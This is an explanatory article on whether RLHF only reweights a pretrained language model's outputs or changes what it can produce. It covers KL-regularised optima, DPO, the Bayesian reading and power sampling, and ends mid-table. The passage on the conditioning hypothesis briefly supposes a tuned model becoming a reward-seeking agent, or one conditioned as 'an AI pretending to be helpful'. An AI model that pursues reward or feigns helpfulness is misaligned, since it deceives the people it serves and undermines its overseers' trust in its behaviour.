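# Whether RLHF only reweights a pretrained model's outputs or changes what it can produce

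## Language models, preference training and the question in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers apply it to a pretrained model, a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Together with related methods, RLHF turns that network into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

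Researchers disagree about what this training does. One view is that the pretrained model could already produce everything the assistant will say, and training only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The other is that training changes what the model can produce, by adding abilities, making it unable to give some answers, or both. Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise wording, and clearing it up requires some basic probability.

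### Next tokens and whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

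To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here π is the policy, meaning the rule by which the model assigns probabilities to answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.9, the answer has a probability of about one in 38,000. If each has probability 0.95, the answer's probability is about one in 170. A small increase at every position therefore makes the answer more than 200 times as likely.

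The simplest way to pick each token is to take the most likely one. Most systems instead draw each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that drawing tokens one after another in this way gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole answers.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the model draws a token. It divides every score by a number T, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Hydari and Iqbal's four tokens then have the following probabilities.

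| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, without changing the ranking or removing any tokens. With truncation, the sampling software, rather than the model, sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Many systems keep only the k most likely tokens, or the smallest set that holds, say, 95 percent of the probability. This helps keep implausible tokens out of long answers. Aboulalaâ calculates that if such tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one.

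### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in the debate. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The customer-service distribution has an entropy of 0.48 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.96 at temperature 1 and 1.24 at temperature 2. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39 nats, which occurs when all four are equally likely.

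Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

Q is the distribution at temperature 0.5 and P is the one at temperature 1. The four terms are 0.270, −0.073, −0.051 and −0.003, which sum to 0.14 nats. Swapping Q and P gives 0.20 nats, so the order matters.

RLHF computes the KL divergence with the policy in training first and a fixed reference model second. In this order, as Lambert explains in his textbook on RLHF, the divergence is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little. It increases much less when the policy puts little probability where the reference put more. A policy that dropped "deny request" entirely and rescaled the other three options would have a divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy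 has kept the rare answers.

### From pretrained model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts the network to give high probability to a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, produces a two-sentence answer with Bush's name and his dates in office.

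The standard method for turning a pretrained model into one that follows instructions goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continued GPT-3's next-token training on example answers written by hired labellers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences as a single score for each output.

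The last stage was policy optimisation, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The coefficient β controls how strongly the model is penalised for departing from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the reward move it further. The policy that maximises this expression has an exact form, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. This operation is called reward tilting. The reference model was the SFT model, not GPT-3, so the penalty did not limit or undo whatever SFT had already changed.

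Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same optimum but trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics or code, and developers often omit the KL penalty. Current training recipes combine these methods over many rounds, so it is hard to attribute a difference between a pretrained and a tuned model to RLHF in particular.

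The question already arose with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, as InstructGPT readily did, but only with more careful prompting. Some of what training appeared to add was therefore already available from GPT-3 through better prompting, though a gap remained.

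### What "only reweights" could mean

The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known statement of the sceptical view. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supported the hypothesis by comparing pretrained and tuned models token by token. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first, and the differences were mainly stylistic, such as in transitions and safety disclaimers.

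Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning and to score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. *Represented but misread* (2026) complicates the question by tracing a decline in models' judgements about texts to post-training changes that reached the early layers. The representation of the text had largely survived, but the tuned models used it worse.

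The dispute is hard to settle partly because the superficial alignment hypothesis had no precise definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that its defenders rely on three different facts: a thousand or so examples can be enough to adapt a model, changing under 1 percent of its parameters can be enough, and a well-made prompt is sometimes enough. They propose a common measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. Their results give both sides some support. Pretraining made strong scores possible, but the programs needed to reach them could be gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

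The claim that RLHF only reweights a pretrained model's outputs is trivially true if any change in probabilities counts as reweighting. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit has some positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash*. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give non-zero probability even to token strings that spell a word in pieces the tokeniser would never produce. One can therefore always divide the tuned model's probability for an answer by the pretrained model's, call the ratio a weight, and call the tuned model a reweighting. But the same division works for any two models with the same vocabulary, including two that have no training in common, so the claim in this sense gives no information about RLHF.

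A claim worth testing has to restrict the weights, or say which answers count. At least five readings are in circulation.

1. *No string goes from zero to positive probability.* This is the trivial version. It holds for every softmax model, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and any truncation during sampling.

2. *Training merely sharpens next-token probabilities.* Each next-token distribution is the pretrained model's, raised to a power above one and rescaled, as if someone had lowered the temperature. Taken strictly, this forbids any change in the ranking of tokens, so a single position where the two models prefer different tokens refutes it. *The Unlocking Spell* found such positions, if not many, and the reading can survive only as an approximation.

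3. *Training reweights whole answers by their reward.* The weight on each answer is the exponential of its reward divided by β. The reward has to be the one used in training. If it may be chosen afterwards, some reward will fit any pair of models, and the claim is empty again. In ordinary RLHF the starting distribution is also the SFT model's, so even a perfect fit would leave the step from pretraining to SFT unexplained.

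4. *The effective support stays the same.* The answers that turn up in a feasible number of samples are the same before and after. This depends on the budget. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100 samples and a 98 percent chance of appearing in 4,096. Most studies of whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems test a version of this reading, counting the problems solved at least once in k attempts.

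5. *Whatever the pretrained model could be prompted to say, the tuned model still can.* This reading ranges over all prompts, so measurements on one prompt cannot settle it. It also needs some care, since most assistants will repeat a sentence on request. The interesting cases are those in which the model has to produce a view, a style or a spread of different answers itself, without a copy in front of it.

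The customer-service example shows how these readings differ. Suppose the four options are complete answers, the reward model gives 4 points to asking for clarification and none to anything else, and β equals 1. Reward tilting then moves the probabilities from 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 to 0.074, 0.023, 0.900 and 0.002. This reweights whole answers by reward, as the third reading requires, and no answer's probability has risen from zero. But the option that ranked third now ranks first, which no amount of sharpening could achieve. The effective support has probably shrunk as well, since the chance of seeing "deny request" at least once in 100 samples drops from 86 percent to 20 percent. These probabilities all belong to one prompt, so we cannot tell from them whether the model would still deny the request if its instructions told it to.

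Wu and colleagues found a similar divergence in real models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the average entropy of some models' next-token choices while lowering the entropy of their final answers. These models became less certain about the next token on average but gave fewer distinct answers. Someone looking only for sharper next-token probabilities would have missed this narrowing.

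## The distribution that KL-regularised training aims at

The claim that RLHF reweights whole answers by their reward rests on an exact result that can be proved in a few lines of algebra. For any bounded reward and any positive β, reward tilting gives the only policy that maximises the training objective.

### Deriving the optimum

The derivation here follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Take a single prompt x. Write π₀ for the reference model, π for the policy and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y. Training tries to maximise

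J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. Each term in both sums carries the factor π(y|x), so the sums combine, and −β comes out in front:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) { log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β }

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the expression in braces is a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log { π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] }

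This would be a KL divergence if the products π₀ exp(r/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so the next step divides them by their total, Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing each product with Z(x) π*(y|x) gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not involve π, so training cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when π equals π*.

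The KL divergence in the last line measures how far the policy is from π*, while the one in the penalty measures how far it has moved from the reference model. Maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*, and any policy other than π* falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] × exp{[r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β}

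Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds.

### Four answers at three values of β

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the rarest answer is also the best. At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.665 and 0.201, which add up to Z = 2.281. Dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the third column.

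| Answer (reward) | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 60% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 0.002% |
| B (1) | 30% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 0.13% |
| C (2) | 9% | 29.2% | 41.8% | 5.7% |
| D (3) | 1% | 8.8% | 34.3% | 94.2% |
| Average reward | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.05 | 2.94 |
| KL from reference, in nats | 0 | 0.38 | 1.64 | 4.25 |

At β = 1 the best answer is still the least likely of the four. Its odds relative to A have improved twentyfold, but it started out 60 times less likely than A. At β = 0.5 the second-best answer is the most likely, and at β = 0.2 the best one has nearly all the probability.

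At β = 1, the optimum scores 1.20 − 0.38 = 0.82 on the objective, and leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.51. Always giving answer D scores 3 − 4.61 = −1.61, because raising D's probability from 1 percent to 100 percent incurs a KL penalty of log 100 nats. At β = 0.2, that penalty is only 0.92 points, so always giving D scores 2.08, almost as much as the optimum's 2.09.

### How DPO uses the formula

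The formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

At β = 1, the probability of answer C rose from 9 percent to 29.2 percent. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 1.175, and adding log Z (0.825) gives the answer's reward of 2.

For a real language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. DPO avoids the problem by using pairs of answers. Like most reward models in RLHF, it assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers a to b depends only on the difference in reward:

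P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels when the rewards are written in terms of π*:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log [π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π*(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, then adjusts that policy to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. It draws no samples during training.

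Under these formulas, even a mild preference can have a large effect. If people prefer a to b 60 percent of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model π* multiplies the odds of a against b by 1.5 to the power 1/β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which gives a factor of 2.25, and β = 0.1 by default, which gives a factor of about 58.

The reversed formula also shows why the reward has to be fixed in advance, because almost any tuned model π is the best policy for the reward β log(π/π₀). *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) uses this fact to extend a result about RLHF to all preference-aligned models, including those trained without an explicit reward.

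### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) measures how well each output fits the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

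In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.25 and 1. Multiplying each answer's probability by its probability of being inoffensive gives 0.2 for both, so the posterior gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same result for the probability of each answer, given that the answer is inoffensive.

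The parallel is looser at other values of β. A small β counts the same evidence many times. With β = 0.1, for example, the formula raises each chance to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all passed the same text, and the first answer's probability falls to about four in a million.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why RLHF needs a KL penalty. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the objective penalises any probability on a lower-scoring answer. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

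They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. RLHF changes the network's parameters to approximate π*, but one could also leave the network unchanged and filter its outputs. For the four answers at β = 1, one would sample from the reference model and keep A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The kept answers follow π* exactly, but each one requires about nine samples. At β = 0.2, each requires about 94. In this sense, the reference model could already produce everything in the target, given enough samples.

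### A distribution or a decision-maker

Korbak and colleagues think that even if one answer were the best, we would not want a model that gave only that answer. A full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and comparing many samples often works better than taking the single most likely output.

Other alignment researchers replied that if the reward captures what we want, a system that makes decisions has no reason to choose at random among better and worse options. Someone who wants ten different drafts should reward variety directly, because the spread of text on the web is not a particularly good guide to how those drafts should differ. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring and stops the policy from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. Rafailov and colleagues similarly justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model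 is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and they also use the penalty to preserve diversity.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak replies that we will never be certain of having the right reward. Human text carries a lot of information about what people want, so staying close to it protects against mistakes in the reward. This seems right as long as reward models have exploitable errors, but it justifies caution about the reward rather than randomness in itself.

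Part of the disagreement is about what the model is for. A model used as a knowledge base or a predictor should presumably reproduce a distribution. One that sends queries to a search engine and acts on the results is closer to a decision-maker, and its developers have more reason to set β to a small value or zero. When β is small enough, π* keeps little of the reference model's spread, except among answers whose rewards are nearly equal.

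### From the optimum to the trained model

The algebra allows π to be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that π* may not be among them. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and the network learns only from the answers it samples.

A policy can get most of the available score without ever giving D, the best answer. If it otherwise matches π* at β = 0.5, it scores 1.02, against a maximum of 1.23. Training might well end up with such a policy. If the policy still gives D 1 percent of the time and training draws eight answers to the prompt, there is a 92 percent chance that none of them is D.

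*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats mode collapse, in which a tuned model gets stuck on a few high-reward outputs, as a sign that real training departs from the theoretical limit. It attributes the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to things people write, whereas RLHF penalises it for writing things people would not approve of and does little to make it produce everything they would approve of. But π* can itself be narrow, as the last column of the table shows, so a loss of diversity does not prove that training missed its target.

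Comparing methods gives better evidence of a gap. DPO and conventional RLHF aim at the same optimum, π*, but Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better, so at least one of them did not reach π*. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) explicitly treats alignment as learning a target distribution. It proves for three methods that the KL divergence from the target to the learned policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the amount of data n grows. These guarantees depend on an assumption about how people's preferences relate to the target.

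Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It offers little help in choosing β or other training settings. It also takes the reward model as given, although reward models have exploitable errors and labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

They also say that the account does not explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022. The formula may partly explain this. In the four-answer example, the gain in average reward over the reference model is 1.13, 1.20 and 1.18 times the square root of the KL divergence at the three values of β. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution, the gain is exactly proportional to the square root. However,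 these figures compare separate optima, whereas Bai and colleagues followed training runs in progress, and the formula does not imply that a run must pass through one optimum after another.

Developers may also limit how far the policy moves by stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues discuss experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward it was meant to approximate. They suspect that the choice between a penalty and early stopping matters little in practice, but they do not think the proof of convergence to π* applies to early stopping.

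The formula for π* does not determine how even a perfectly trained model will behave on prompts outside the training set. It is derived one prompt at a time, and the full objective averages only over the training prompts. Training will still change behaviour on other prompts, because the same parameters produce the answers to all of them. A model could match π* on every training prompt and still have lost the ability to write in some style that no training prompt called for.

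The other is the SFT step that usually produces the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they made a reference model by training on the preferred answers. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training that SFT minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the example answers to the model. This penalises the model heavily for giving low probability to any example, however unlikely it was under the pretrained model.

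### Training without a KL penalty

Much current reinforcement learning does not use this objective. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. These recipes instead limit how far the policy drifts from the version of itself that generated the training samples.

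When β is zero, the formula for π* no longer applies. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, every policy that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward, and which one training finds depends on the learning algorithm.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a reward-maximising policy close to the starting model. They prove this for right-or-wrong rewards, under regularity conditions and for a convex family of policies, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. If the family contains every distribution, the result is the starting model restricted to correct answers and rescaled. If only C and D are correct in the four-answer example, training should give C 90 percent and D 10 percent, preserving their original ratio of nine to one. This distribution is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero, so under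 these assumptions training without a penalty still reweights the starting model.

The proof does not cover neural networks, because they do not form a convex family, but the experimental results are consistent with its conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but reduced scores on the unrelated tests more.

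They then separated two possible causes on the science questions: where the samples came from and whether training pushed down wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took its examples from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The source of the samples therefore mattered more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to the model's own samples rather than to KL regularisation. SFT reduced forgetting substantially when it used fresh samples at every pass through the data, but samples from the initial model alone were not enough.

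Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting across training methods from the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71 percent in the language models. The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the direction in the RLHF penalty. It grows large when the trained model stops producing something the starting model used to produce. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models of moderate size and leave open whether the relationship holds for the largest ones.

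### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether the Bayesian reading also describes what a tuned model does internally. They think of a pretrained model as a predictor of text in the world. A prompt conditions that prediction on some text having appeared. RLHF might condition it on something less direct, such as the next text being text that people would rate as helpful. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned in this way rather than, for example, an agent that pursues high reward. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

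Korbak proves that the best possible policy, π*, is a conditioned version of the reference model. He distinguishes this theorem from the much stronger claim that models trained in practice are best understood as conditional predictors.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. A pretrained model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training could lead the model to use this machinery to choose its own outputs. Alternatively, the condition that RLHF imposes could be so complicated that an agent that works out what will earn reward is a simpler solution. In the hypothesis's favour, training starts from a model that already predicts text, and a KL penalty or some continued pretraining pushes it to keep doing so.

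Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be unclear what the model has been conditioned on. A reward of 1 for pictures containing a cat and 0 for all others corresponds to a simple condition, at least when training maximises it fully. A reward for pictures that people find beautiful could teach the model to predict a more beautiful world, or just the taste of a particular rater. A reward for helpfulness is compatible with both the condition "this is a very helpful AI" and the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which would at least make the intended condition explicit.

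The formula for π* specifies only the probabilities of outputs, so it cannot show whether the trained model is a predictor of helpful text or an agent seeking reward. The two could give the same probabilities on every training prompt and behave differently on others. Hubinger and colleagues cite one result that fits their hypothesis. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, larger models mostly started from a higher true reward and did not gain much more from training than smaller ones, as one would expect if pretraining gives larger models a better prior. But Hubinger and colleagues concede that other accounts of RLHF would probably have predicted the same thing.

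## Why reweighting whole answers differs from sharpening next-token probabilities

The formula for π* gives the probability of a whole answer, but a language model writes one token at a time. Rewriting the formula for next tokens shows that reward tilting, unlike lowering the temperature, can move an unlikely token to the top of the ranking if good answers tend to follow it.

### The optimum for a single token

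Let s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and let a be a candidate for the next token. Under π*, the probability of a is the total probability of the answers that begin with s and then a, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Z(x) appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × M(s, a) / M(s)

Here M(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write after s, and M(s, a) is the same average after adding a. Writing V(s) for β log M(s) gives

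π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × exp{[V(s, a) − V(s)] / β}

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach this result from reinforcement learning theory, in which V is a "soft" value function. They treat each token as an action and work backwards from the end of the answer. The value of a finished answer is its reward, and every earlier value follows from the values one token later:

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp[V(s, a) / β]

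Before the first token, V equals β log Z(x), so the token-level and whole-answer formulas describe the same distribution.

The soft value lies between the average reward of the continuations and the best reward among them. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the best when β is small. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so one token's probability rises relative to another's only if its continuations have a higher soft value. Where every candidate leads to equally good answers, the probabilities don't change.

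The change should therefore be uneven across an answer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a small model they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The ratio between the trained and reference probabilities changed mostly at the altered words, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This example does not measure the effect, but a uniform change of temperature would not produce such a pattern.

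### A rare first token with better endings

Suppose an answer starts with token A (probability 0.9) or token B (0.1), followed by either a good or a bad ending. The good ending follows A 5 percent of the time and B 90 percent of the time. A good ending earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns nothing. With β = 0.25, exp(r/β) is 54.6 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one, so

M(A) = 0.05 × 54.6 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.68

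M(B) = 0.90 × 54.6 + 0.10 × 1 = 49.24

Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 3.31 for A and 4.92 for B. Dividing by their sum raises B's probability from 10 percent to 60 percent. The soft values are 0.33 for A and 0.97 for B, while the average rewards are 0.05 and 0.90. A's soft value is far above its average reward because the exponential gives extra weight to A's rare good ending.

Tilting also raises the chance of a good ending after A from 5 to 74 percent, which is why A keeps 40 percent of the probability. As β approaches zero, B's probability approaches only 67 percent, because "A, good" and "B, good" receive the same reward and so keep their original odds of one to two.

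### Two kinds of sharpening

Sharpening can apply to each token or to the whole answer. Lowering the temperature to T sharpens each next-token distribution separately, with a power of α = 1/T. Whole-answer sharpening raises the probability of each complete answer to the power α and rescales once, over all answers. The result is called the power distribution:

π_α(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^α / Σ π₀(y′ | x)^α

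With α = 2, the two methods give the following results for the A/B example, if each ending is a single fixed string.

| Answer | Reference | Reward tilting, β = 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 | Whole-answer power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 4.5% | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| A, bad ending | 85.5% | 10.4% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| B, good ending | 9.0% | 59.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| B, bad ending | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
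| All good endings | 13.5% | 89.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Both kinds of sharpening favour A with a bad ending, because it was the likeliest answer to begin with. Neither uses the reward.

The two kinds of sharpening are nearly the same here, but they can come apart. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at a low temperature does not in general produce the power distribution. The next-token probabilities of the power distribution are proportional to

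π₀(a | s)^α × Σ π₀(z | s, a)^α

where z runs over all continuations. Temperature gives only the first factor. The sum looks ahead, as the soft value does, but it measures how concentrated the continuations are and not how good they are. It is large when one continuation has most of the probability and small when many share it.

Suppose the bad ending after A is split evenly among 100 different wrong endings. The most likely single answer is now B with the good ending, at 9 percent. Squaring whole-answer probabilities raises B to 47 percent and the total for good endings to 58 percent. Temperature 0.5 still lowers B to 1.2 percent, because that adjustment doesn't depend on what follows. A change in the ranking of next tokens therefore does not by itself rule out whole-answer sharpening, which can also change that ranking.

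Under the power distribution, two answers that were equally likely stay equally likely, even if one is right and the other wrong. Reward tilting makes the one with the higher reward more likely. If two answers have the same reward, tilting preserves their odds, while squaring their probabilities changes odds of one to two into one to four.

### When likely answers are correct

The power distribution is a case of reward tilting. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that if the reward is the reference model's log-probability for the answer, then exp(r/β) equals π₀ to the power 1/β, so the optimum is π₀ to the power 1 + 1/β. Claiming that training sharpens whole answers therefore means claiming that the reward ranks answers as the reference model already did.

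Tomihari and Sato also show when this kind of sharpening helps. As α increases, average correctness changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. This covariance is positive when correct answers tend to be more likely. In the A/B example, the covariance starts at −0.28 if the bad ending is one string and at +0.25 if the bad ending consists of 100 strings. Sharpening therefore lowers correctness in the first case and raises it in the second.

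The experiments fit the theory. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 51 percent correctly with standard sampling, 68 percent at temperature 0.25, and 71 percent with approximate power sampling at α = 4. For a network with random weights, power sampling raised the log-probability of the outputs, but accuracy stayed at zero.

### Sampling from a sharpened model without training

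Karan and Du asked whether sharpening alone could match reinforcement learning. The power distribution's normalising sum is as hard to compute as Z(x), so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which requires only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Their sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It randomly keeps or discards the rewrite, with odds that depend on the two versions' probabilities raised to the fourth power. After ten rewrite attempts, it adds the next block. For a typical MATH500 answer, this method generated about nine times as many tokens as standard sampling.

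They compared this sampler with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, by training the same three models with GRPO on the MATH training problems. They tested both methods on MATH500, programming (HumanEval), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers). The first three columns give the percentage correct, and the last gives a win rate adjusted for answer length.

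| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
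| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Standard sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

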